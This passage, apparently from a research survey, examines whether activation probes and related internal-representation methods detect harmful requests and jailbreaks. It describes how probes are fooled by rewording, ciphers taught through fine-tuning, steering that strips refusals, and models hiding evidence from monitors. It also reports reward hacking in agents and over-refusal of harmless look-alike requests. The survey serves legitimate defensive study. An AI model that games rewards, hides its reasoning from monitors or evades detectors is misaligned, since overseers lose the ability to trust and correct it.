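| How to make a nerve agent | (4, 1) | 17 | Yes | Yes |
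| How to bake bread | (0, 0) | 0 | No | Yes |
| How to treat nerve agent poisoning | (4, 0) | 16 | Yes | No |
| How to sabotage someone's brakes | (0, 1) | 1 | No | No |

The probe correctly classifies all requests like those in its training data but misclassifies both new kinds. Tests on the original data could not reveal this, because a probe that used only the topic would score as well on that data as one that used only harm.

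Now suppose the developer adds equal numbers of the doctor's question and the saboteur's to the training data. The average harmful activation becomes (2, 1) and the average harmless one (2, 0). The weights are therefore (0, 1), and with a threshold of 0.5 the probe classifies all four requests correctly. The activations always contained the distinction, but the probe could separate the first training set without it.

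### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) found a similar failure in five open models. Schwarz fitted a probe for each model with the same subtraction method, using 100 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The threshold was low enough to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests.

The first test used the remaining AdvBench requests and 250 harmless questions from XSTest, a benchmark that includes questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The second test, Twin-70, has 70 pairs of requests. Each pair has one request for a harmful action and one, similar in form, for legitimate work on the same topic.

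| Result across the five models | AdvBench and XSTest | Twin-70 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests caught | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless twins. Even so, the harmful request scored higher than its twin in 83% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model. The scores therefore partly reflect harm, but they vary so much from pair to pair that no single threshold works well. When Schwarz used some of the pairs to choose a new threshold, the probes misclassified 23% to 33% of the requests in the other pairs.

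Other kinds of classifier, trained on the same 200 requests, flagged at most 21% of the harmless twins but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Schwarz's description of probes as risk detectors that can't judge context fits the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, but Schwarz's other experiments show that it doesn't hold for all probes. On the three models used for this comparison, classifiers trained on matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two further collections of pairs. Two other kinds of probe were trained without matched pairs, on about 3,000 requests that Schwarz had reviewed, covering many harmful and harmless categories. They caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the matched pairs and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones, although they missed more harmful requests in the other collections.

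Matched training may also have succeeded because the pairs contain telltale words. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.955 after training on the same pairs, and activations added no measurable information to it. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz labelled them without a second human reviewer. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but found matching forms of request in only 72% of the pairs.

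However, vocabulary doesn't fully explain the probes' performance. When Schwarz trained word-based classifiers on AdvBench and Alpaca, their AUROC fell to between 0.535 and 0.567 on Twin-70, which is close to chance. The activation probes lost considerably less accuracy.

### Probes that recognise a style or a dataset

Phrasing can mislead a probe as much as topic can. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased those versions in a different style, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless in the cases tested.

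The same probes could also miss plainly harmful requests from an unfamiliar collection. On Llama-3.1-70B, a probe with 99.4% accuracy on data like its training data recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Across seven models and two training sets, the best probe recognised 30.5%. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection and mainly used the last token at the last layer, so their figures are a poor guide to how probes with broader training data would perform. But they are good evidence that near-perfect accuracy on familiar data does not show that a probe will recognise harmful requests in other data.

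Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about types of reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems (abduction means finding the best explanation). Each type came from a different dataset of 250 questions. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate. After the researchers removed the linear effects of the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance.

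The experiment by Sahoo and colleagues can't support their conclusion that the probe detected only format. They removed the effect of the dataset, which amounts to subtracting each dataset's average activation. Since each dataset contained one type of reasoning, this also removed any average difference between the types. The probe's accuracy would have collapsed even if it had detected the type of reasoning perfectly. They acknowledge that their method may remove a genuine signal. It is safer to conclude that nobody can tell what such a probe detects when every label comes from its own dataset.

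Jailbreak detection research often uses datasets that contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests detectors on 17 datasets, and 11 of them are of this kind. A classifier that recognised those 11 datasets could label every prompt in them correctly without detecting an attack.

### Verdicts that ignore the rule

Judging a request can require combining two things, such as what a rule permits and what somebody did. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tested whether probes do this for regulatory compliance, mainly using a probe on the small model Llama-3.2-1B. With a rule and a case description as input, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.952. When the researchers deleted the rule and refitted the probe, the AUROC was 0.955. Substituting a rule from an unrelated field also made no difference.

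This first test is weaker than it looks, because a detector could usually identify a violation from the description without using the rule. A direction fitted to distinguish positive from negative film reviews scored 0.914 on the same cases, so much of the probe's success may come from violations sounding bad.

The researchers therefore built a second test in which neither the rule nor the case is enough. An invented example shows the design:

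| Rule | Company keeps data for 400 days | Company keeps data for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Keep data for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each case appears once with each label, so a detector has to consider the rule and the case together. On 200 such sets, the existing probes had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54. The best probe retrained on the new data reached 0.670. A commercial-style guard model given the rule as an explicit policy scored 0.535. In a separate test, the guard model usually identified the governing clause, but it changed only 7.1% of its verdicts when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the conduct.

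A language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately and 0.849 when it could reason step by step, although the second score comes from only 40 sets and one prompt. The result shows that the task is solvable, but not that solving it requires written reasoning.

A misuse probe doesn't usually need its rule as an input, because its training labels already reflect the rule. But if a company's instructions to the model said that staff may attack certain test servers, and a user asked for help attacking one, the probe would have to connect the request with the permission. OpenAI's safety reasoner, which writes out its reasoning, may be better suited to this than a probe that computes a weighted sum.

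### Evidence for an internal trace of jailbreaks

Other studies report that jailbreaks leave a recognisable pattern in activations. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) compressed the activations from eight open models into 20 numbers per prompt. A simple classifier could then separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, even in early layers. The paper does not claim that these layers cause jailbreaks.

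One system is designed to use this pattern to stop jailbreaks. For each prompt, it estimates at every layer how likely a jailbreak is, and it skips the layers where the estimate exceeds 0.7. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals disabled, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact.

These results show that the detector was useful, but not that the skipped layers were responsible for the jailbreaks. Skipping layers can damage any answer, and Kadali and Papalexakis counted incoherent text as a successful defence. Answers to harmless prompts were mostly undamaged, but this may be because the detector rarely triggered layer skipping for them. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers on the jailbreaks would have been a useful comparison. The test jailbreaks also came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks, and they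 relied mostly on role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules. A detector that recognised only that style of writing could do well on both the training and test jailbreaks.

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) converted the activations at intermediate layers into predictions of the next token and computed each prediction's entropy, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. They then measured how consistently the entropy rose or fell over a prompt. About 69% of the way through the layers, this measure separated harmful from ordinary prompts with an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.759 on Gemma-7b.

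The signal disappeared when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. The averages fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436, so the harmless look-alikes tended to score as more harmful than the harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that they had measured the structure of prompts, not harm. "Jailbreak" is also a loose label for what they detected, because AdvBench, one of their harmful collections, contains direct requests, and they didn't check whether any prompt got a harmful answer. They left comparisons with simple cues, such as length and vocabulary, for later work.

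*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of an internal signal for harm. Chat software adds marker tokens after a user's request. In three open models, activations at the last token of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last marker token grouped mainly by whether the model refused it. Harmless XSTest questions that the models wrongly refused grouped with harmless requests at the first position and with refused requests at the second, so alarming words alone don't explain the result.

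The token position a probe reads matters for a guardrail, because a probe that reads the last marker token may learn to detect the model's decision to refuse. A jailbreak that suppresses refusal could then also keep the probe from flagging the request. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without removing the harm signal, so a probe trained on the harm signal would be more likely to catch them.

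### Controls that tell the explanations apart

All these studies used open models, and only some tested probes on a different kind of data.

| Study | Size of models, in parameters | How the test differed from training |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | 7–32 billion | New pairs with the same topic |
| Wang and colleagues | 4–72 billion | Other datasets and rewritten requests |
| *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* | Mostly 1–8 billion | Altered rules, and cases where rule and case both matter |
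| Sahoo and colleagues | 14 billion | Different questions from the same datasets |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | 2.8–8 billion | Different prompts, with jailbreaks from a related source |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | 7–8 billion | No classifier to train; one test used harmless look-alikes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 7–8 billion | Signals from plain requests, applied to jailbreaks |

None of these studies examined the probes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI run. Larger models might represent the difference between harmful and legitimate work more clearly. AUROC on Twin-70 fell least for the two largest models Schwarz tested, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

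Matched pairs are the most direct way to check whether a probe is detecting topic, because both requests in a pair share the same topic. They work best when the developer also confirms that word counts can't distinguish the two requests in each pair.

Researchers use hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to test probes for false alarms, but one set isn't enough. Schwarz's probes flagged almost no XSTest questions but most of the harmless twins. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions, so even on the same set, the result depends heavily on how researchers build the probe. The Gemini probes also flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary requests.

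Researchers can test whether a probe has only learned the patterns of known attacks by leaving a whole family of attacks out of training. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't test this, because the same techniques appear in both the training and test data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports that its probe averaged 0.849 when researchers fitted it to each dataset and 0.728 when they left the test dataset out of training. A word-based classifier also scored 0.728. When they left out all the safety datasets or all the compliance datasets, performance fell to about chance.

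Researchers can test whether a model uses the direction that a probe reads by adding that direction to the model's activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. This is evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgement. It doesn't prove that the direction represents only harm, because the researchers derived it from collections of prompts that also differ in topic and style.

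Random directions are a useful comparison because any large enough change can disrupt a model. Sahoo and colleagues added a direction linked to one type of reasoning and recovered 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. They used at most 15 problems, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

A probe can be useful without passing an intervention test, but the test result matters more when someone is trying to evade the probe. An attacker can evade a probe that only detects a writing style common in harmful requests by changing the style, and still get a useful answer. Evasion is likely to be harder if the probe detects something the model needs in order to give that answer, because hiding the signal may also make the answer worse.

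### When a defender and an attacker send the same text

Any probe must give the same score to a defender and an attacker who send exactly the same conversation, so better training data cannot help tell them apart. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for a working exploit, and 10 of them are attackers. The probe can flag everyone and obstruct 990 defenders, or flag nobody and let all 10 attackers through.

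The rest of the conversation may provide clues, but an attacker can imitate them. A probe trained on conversations in which defenders mention their authorisation might learn to give lower scores to anyone who claims to be authorised.

The missing evidence has to come from outside the text. Schwarz suggests checking users' roles, what they own and what they have permission to do, but did not test such a system. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's vetted access are attempts to supply this kind of evidence. They matter most to people such as the penetration testers whose legitimate work the safeguards interrupt.

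The right response can depend on who sent the request, even when the probe's score is the same. A request for an exploit might warrant a normal answer if it comes from verified security staff, few of whom are attackers, but a weaker model's answer if it comes from an anonymous account.

An attacker can get past verification by stealing an account or misusing a legitimate one. Schwarz therefore recommends keeping the other controls on even when the probe score is low, and not letting a high score alone override trusted evidence about the user.

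## Does reading internal representations give more control than training or filtering?

No published experiment has shown that reading internal representations gives more control than training or filtering. Reading activations to detect misuse takes little compute, and it can catch requests written in codes that an ordinary text filter can't decode. But detectors built on a map of a model's internal concepts have rarely outperformed plain probes, and methods that alter activations often increase the number of harmless requests a model refuses.

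The claim combines three ideas that people often treat as one, though any of them could be true while the others are false. The first is that activations might hold information that is missing from the text. The second is that understanding how a model arranges its concepts might lead to better detectors than fitting a probe to labelled examples. The third is that changing activations might control a model better than detecting harm and blocking it.

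### What "internal geometry" means

An activation is a list of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. Internal geometry is how these points are arranged, including which texts have points close together and which lines or surfaces the points vary along.

In the simplest case, a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a hypothetical model with three neurons. A researcher averages its activations on texts about cats, gets (0.8, 0, 0.35), and treats the line from (0, 0, 0) to that point as the "cat" direction. A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along such a direction.

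A concept can also spread over many directions. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, fitted a probe for harmful requests, removed the direction it used, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this 500 times. Performance stayed almost perfect for the first 100 directions and above chance until about the 300th. They conclude that harm occupies a region, so a probe that uses one direction could miss harm that lies along another. This may be too strong, because their harmful and harmless prompts also differed in topic and style, and some of the first 100 directions may reflect those differences.

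Concepts may also lie on curved surfaces. Suppose four harmless requests have the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which lie on a circle, and a harmful request has the activation (0, 0). The harmful point is the average of the harmless ones, so its logit in any linear probe is the average of theirs. At least one harmless request must score at least as high as the harmful one, so no threshold can separate the harmful request from all four. A detector that measured distance from the centre could. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe can often find another direction that separates them.

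### Who makes the argument

The most prominent advocate is Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining and changing models' internal workings. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Eric Ho, wants to make neural networks "easy to understand, design, and fix from the inside out". In an essay on what it calls intentional design, Goodfire compares ordinary training to an "open loop" system, which acts without checking the result, like a heater on a timer. The company believes interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, can make training more like a thermostat.

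Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off before the release. Goodfire argues that better tools for examining the model's internals might have let them trace that feeling to a specific cause.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in this view and has since raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic is an investor, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable.

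Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a newsletter post from October 2026, applies the argument to jailbreaks. The post argues that if researchers solved interpretability, developers could run something like a near-perfect brain scan on models in use and see when an attacker had jailbroken one. It concedes that the field is very far from that point, so the case for a future tool is much stronger than the case for any existing one.

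### Do activations hold information that the text hides?

Ciphers are a good test of whether reading internal representations gives more control than filtering, because a filter can't judge a message it can't decode. Youstra and colleagues studied attacks on fine-tuning services, which let customers train a private copy of a developer's model on their own examples. An attacker first teaches the model a cipher using harmless text, then trains it to answer harmful questions in that cipher. In one cipher, each line of an innocent-looking poem ends with a word of the hidden message.

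The researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-70B in this way and compared four monitors. The probe read the last token's activation at layer 32. Its training data covered several copies of the model and four of the seven ciphers below. The table shows the share of harmful enciphered requests that each monitor caught.

| Monitor | Message in first words of lines | Message in last words of lines | Five ciphers that replace letters |
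|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| A Claude Sonnet model, prompted | 45.8% | 80.7% | 100% |
| The fine-tuned model, asked to judge the request | 87.4% | 88.5% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Probe | 100% | 99.3% | 96.8–100% |

The probe was the only monitor that did well on every cipher, including the three not in its training data. But this doesn't prove that it detected harm. The researchers tested the maliciously trained copies only on harmful messages, so a detector that flagged anything in cipher would have scored 100%. That probably explains Claude's perfect results in the last column, since it was instructed to reject encrypted messages and scrambled letters are easy to spot. The probe could also have learned to flag ciphers rather than harm. When Youstra and colleagues trained it only on plain text, it did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers, and adding a single family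 of ciphers to the training data improved it sharply.

He and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a probe on ordinary text, then applied it to enciphered text without retraining it. When Llama 3.1 8B couldn't read the ciphers, the probe's AUROC was about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. After they fine-tuned the model to read them, the AUROC rose to as much as 98.85%. The probe's training data contained no enciphered text, so the probe couldn't have learned to associate ciphers with harm, and the improvement must have come from the model's new ability to decode the text.

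The two results also show that a probe's advantage comes from the guarded model having already decoded the message. Anyone with the key could recover the harmful content from the text, and a probe gains nothing if the model can't read the message. Asking the same model for a verdict also uses its decoding, which is why the fine-tuned model caught at least 87% of the requests in every cipher. Probes therefore have a large advantage over an outside monitor that lacks the key, but a smaller one over other ways of using the guarded model. This is consistent with Oldfield and colleagues' finding that access to a model's original computations improved monitoring very little.

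An attacker who controls the fine-tuning might also train the model to hide the signal from a probe. Youstra and colleagues did not test such attacks. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) found that probes in layers 14 to 16 stayed accurate after harmful fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning was meant to remove refusals, not to fool a probe.

### Does understanding the geometry produce better detectors?

The main tool for mapping a model's concepts is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

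activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Almost all the f values are zero for any given token. Ideally, every direction corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as mentions of living rooms. A probe can use the f values in place of the raw activation. If the decomposition were good, such a probe should need fewer examples and be less likely to learn irrelevant patterns.

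Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to a set of five standard methods improved performance on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. Adding the autoencoder probes slightly lowered average performance. The probes also gave no meaningful advantage when there were only a handful of training examples, one class was rare, or some labels were deliberately corrupted.

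Most of the apparent benefit of autoencoder probes came from reading more of the text. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. The figure rose to 19.6% when they used each feature's highest value across the whole text, but the standard probes were still reading only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the standard methods included an attention probe, which can also draw on every token.

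The autoencoder probes also did worse on unfamiliar data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it hardly responded to the phrase in other languages. An attacker could evade a guardrail with that weakness by switching languages.

OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) reported more positive results for sparse autoencoders in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They trained one with about 512,000 features on GPT-4o's activations and tested it on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and film review sentiment. With enough training data, probes on the autoencoder's features generally beat probes on the last token's raw activation, and ten features were almost enough to detect harassment.

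Tillman and Mossing did not test the most relevant alternative, which is to compute a score at each token and then smooth the scores or take their maximum, as the probes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. They did try taking the maximum of each number in the raw activations across all tokens, which didn't help, but this combines numbers from unrelated tokens. They also did not test attention probes, so part of their gain may again have come from reading every token. Training on English and testing on other languages hurt the autoencoder probes more than the plain ones. They also report informally that a much smaller moderation model trained on more data did as well as or slightly better than their best methods on the moderation tasks.

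Autoencoders take more computation than plain probes, though the difference can be modest. For activations as wide as Gemma 3 27B's, computing all 512,000 features would take 2 × 512,000 × 5,376, or about 5.5 billion operations per token. That is two thirds of the computation needed to run Gemma 3 4B as an external classifier. Tillman and Mossing's probes needed only the 1,000 most useful features, which would take about 11 million operations per token. A plain probe on one layer takes about 11,000.

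None of the probes that developers have described in detail depends on a map of concepts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues fitted their probes to labelled examples and chose between designs by testing them, as did Google DeepMind's researchers. Audits of what probes respond to have shown that fitting to labels has its own problems, but better examples, rather than better maps, fixed much of the trouble.

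Understanding a model's internals can still help developers improve a simple probe. Zhao and colleagues found that signals for harm and for refusal are strongest at different tokens, which gives developers a reason to train a probe at one position instead of another. Understanding a model and fitting a probe to it are therefore less opposed than the debate suggests.

Methods for reading internal representations may also improve. In October 2026, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons in modern models are much easier to interpret than researchers had thought. He preliminarily estimated that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* reports that some OpenAI staff treated the work as a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers called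 it fine. Mowshowitz considers it important but overstated. For guardrails, the useful next step would be to build a misuse detector from these neurons and compare it with a good attention probe.

### Does changing activations work better than blocking?

A developer can act on activations directly instead of waiting for a detector to flag a request. The basic method, steering, adds a direction to each activation while the model runs:

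new activation = old activation + α × direction

The constant α sets the strength of the steering. *Representation Engineering*, the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, popularised this form of control. Steering adds almost no computation, but a direction can affect more than the intended behaviour, and a large α can push the activation into a part of the space that the model never uses. For example, if a concept lies on a circle, a straight line from one side to the other passes through the empty middle.

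Youstra and colleagues steered a model along one of their harm directions while it answered a request for help with hacking. At a strength of 10, the model gave instructions with a disclaimer, and raising the strength to 15 was enough to remove the disclaimer. The same steering didn't noticeably change its answer to a harmless question about cybersecurity. The demonstration only covered individual prompts, but it shows that the direction affects compliance and that someone with access to the activations can use it to cause a jailbreak.

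*No Two Devils Alike* reports that after an attacker fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests, its upper layers tended to override steering signals added in earlier layers. Middle-layer probes still worked on the same attacked models, so reading a signal doesn't guarantee that changing it will control the model.

Circuit breakers, a method that Andy Zou and others introduced in 2024, build the change into the model's weights. Training pushes the activations for harmful content until they are at right angles to the original model's, and keeps the activations for harmless content close to the originals. When the trained model starts to produce something harmful, its activations no longer support a coherent answer. Because the method doesn't rely on a classifier to flag harmful content, developers have no threshold to set, but they also have no record that could lead to a review or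 a ban.

More recent work has tried to alter only the parts of a model that a particular jailbreak exploits. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, studied a jailbreak that puts a request in the past tense, as in "How did people make a Molotov cocktail?" By comparing successful and failed attacks, they identified a few attention heads, small components within the layers, that were active mainly in the successful ones. Switching these heads off reduced the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for random heads.

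They then learned multipliers, one for each number in those heads' outputs, that made refusals more likely. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole model on refusals with the multipliers in place, then removed the multipliers. The table compares this method with others on two of the four models tested. "Look-alikes refused" is the share of harmless requests that sound alarming that the model declined, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

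| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks that worked | Qwen2.5-7B: look-alikes refused | Gemma-2-9B: attacks that worked | Gemma-2-9B: look-alikes refused | Gemma-2-9B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 51% | 12.9% | 38% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Fine-tuning, 5% refusal examples | 47% | 38.8% | 0% | 89.0% | 43.1% |
| Fine-tuning, 30% refusal examples | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 94.9% | 65.1% |
| Representation engineering | 46% | 12.8% | 34% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
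| Circuit breakers | 47% | 13.1% | 36% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| RepBend, a related method | 30% | 12.2% | 27% | 84.7% | 72.1% |
| Multipliers only | 37% | 42.6% | 26% | 72.4% | 50.3% |
| ASGuard, the full method | 8% | 70.5% | 19% | 88.0% | 72.2% |

Park and colleagues describe their method as minimising unnecessary refusals, but on Qwen it raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 12.9% to 70.5%. Using the multipliers alone also lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 22 points, a serious loss of ability that the final fine-tuning step avoided.

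Random refusal is a crude baseline for these results. Suppose a developer refused requests at random, by subject, so that rewording a refused request wouldn't help. To refuse 70.5% of look-alikes on Qwen, the developer would have to refuse about 66% of the requests the model now answers, which would cut successful attacks from 51% to about 17%. ASGuard cut them to 8%, which is better than random refusal, but by less than the drop from 51% suggests. For Gemma, the same calculation gives 15%, so ASGuard's 19% is worse than random refusal. ASGuard did clearly better than random refusal on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

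RepBend's result on Qwen is arguably the most encouraging in the table. The method cut successful attacks from 51% to 30% without more refusals of harmless requests, though the model also refused slightly fewer openly toxic ones. RepBend had no such success on Gemma. Circuit breakers barely helped on Qwen or Gemma, but on OLMo they reduced successful attacks from 28% to 20%, also without more refusals of harmless requests. These methods can work, but their results vary too much between models for a developer to rely on them without testing.

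The experiment did not include a probe that blocks past-tense attacks, so it can't show whether changing activations is better than detecting and blocking. It also doesn't cleanly separate shaping representations from training, because circuit breakers and ASGuard both use internal signals to decide how to train the model, and the developer then runs an ordinary model with new weights.

### Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking

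Goodfire's best-known evidence concerns a different problem, reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to measure, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studied three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents and reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

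To find an internal signal for this behaviour, the researchers wrote simple synthetic coding examples and subtracted the average activation on examples without hacking from the average on examples with it. They then searched ordinary internet text for passages whose activations lay furthest along the resulting direction. One passage described computer makers who designed machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, and another described an image program that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the coding examples, so the direction seems to represent something more general than a style of code.

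Goodfire says its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. Written reasoning may also be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. If a model leaves evidence out of its text, activations may be one of the few remaining places to find it.

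These results don't transfer directly to jailbreaks. A reward-hacking monitor detects behaviour the model produces on its own, whereas a jailbreak comes from a person who can keep changing the prompt until the monitor misses it. Reward hacking is also far more common than misuse, so at the same error rates, a much larger share of a reward-hacking monitor's flags will be correct. The reported hacking rates may also depend on a broad definition of hacking, since Goodfire's examples include models that recognise they are in an evaluation or think about hidden tests.

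### Training a model with a probe's signal

In November 2026, Goodfire announced that it had used probes to change how models are trained. Booth describes the experiment in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Models received maths puzzles and a file with the answers, which they were told not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire added a penalty based on a probe's signal, and says that this technique sharply reduces cheating. So far, the company has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones.

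If this works at scale, it would be a good example of internal signals giving more control than rewards based on answers alone. The main objection is that the model can avoid the penalty equally well by not cheating or by cheating in a way the probe doesn't detect. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the company's earlier plans, says that many people have warned against this kind of training because optimising against a detector eventually ruins it. The post adds that Goodfire's approach may be different because it splits each training update into meaningful parts and chooses which to apply, but its author doesn't know whether that is enough.

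A developer who trained a model against its only jailbreak probe might see fewer flags but have no way to tell whether the model had become safer. Keeping a second probe out of training would help, but only if training didn't also make the signal undetectable to that probe.

### The case for training, and for asking the model

OpenAI calls alignment, which means training a model to behave as intended, "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, and treats monitoring as an additional layer. It was writing about harmful actions that a model takes on its own, not about jailbreaks.

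OpenAI also credits new safety training for much of Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks. This is consistent with the large rise in refusals when it tested the model without its production safeguards. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom its systems have flagged as potentially high risk, a measure that relies on both detection and training. Anthropic likewise describes classifiers as one part of a set of safeguards that includes safety training, access controls and offline monitoring.

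Self-assessment, a system that Anthropic described in October 2026, is another alternative to probes. After Claude finishes its answer, it receives a hidden instruction to judge the whole conversation. It then gives a short verdict that can include the type of harm, how urgent the case is and whether it refused. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the system has run since June and covers every Claude model released since Fable 5. The system flags conversations for review but doesn't block anything.

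On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures overlap with the classifier's flags, not the share of all harmful conversations caught. The classifier may have wrongly flagged some of the conversations that self-assessment missed, and both systems may have missed other harmful conversations.

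Citing Anthropic, the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* that each check uses about 10 extra tokens and adds less than 2% to computation, because the model has already processed the conversation. It also reports that when researchers left examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data, the system still caught 90% of those threats. A probe trained on fixed categories might not do this, since its weights reflect only the kinds of harm in its examples.

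Anthropic compares the compute overhead of self-assessment with the roughly 24% that its earlier safeguards added. Its probe-based cascade, which added about 1%, is a more relevant comparison. The cascade also flagged only 0.05% of traffic, or about 50 in every 100,000 conversations. In 100,000 harmless conversations, self-assessment would produce about 1,000 false alarms, 20 times the cascade's total flags. That is acceptable for offline review but would be far too many if each flag led to a refusal.

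Self-assessment also uses the model's internal representations, though without a probe. The model computes its verdict from its activations from the conversation, much as the suffix probe in the 2025 Anthropic experiments used activations after an appended question. Tillman and Mossing tested both methods on GPT-4o and found that combining the model's stated "yes" or "no" with a probe on the same prompt was hardly better than using whichever worked best alone, which suggests that the two draw on much the same information. By contrast, when a probe was paired with an external classifier, the two tended to make different mistakes.

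Probes and self-assessment may fail differently when the model itself is unreliable. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model might learn to give false verdicts about its own output, and that the monitoring question could cue it to do so. A probe that adds no question can't provide that cue. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harm when users deliberately try to evade it.

### What a fair comparison would need

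Published results for the different defences measure different things, so ranking them by their headline figures would be a mistake.

| Defence | Published result | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe-based cascade | Flagged 0.05% of traffic; one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries | About 1% |
| Self-assessment | Caught 78% of a stronger classifier's flags at a 1% false positive rate | Under 2% |
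| Astra's training | Refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks | Not published |
| ASGuard | Cut past-tense attacks to 8–19% on four small models | None when running |

The closest thing to a comparison at equal compute is the 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in which probes matched text classifiers that needed far more compute to run. Every detector in the study guarded the same model, so it did not test the effect of training.

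A fuller test would start from one model and one subject, such as cybersecurity, and give each defence the same budget. The cost per request should include the work done in advance:

cost per request = running cost + one-off cost / number of requests served

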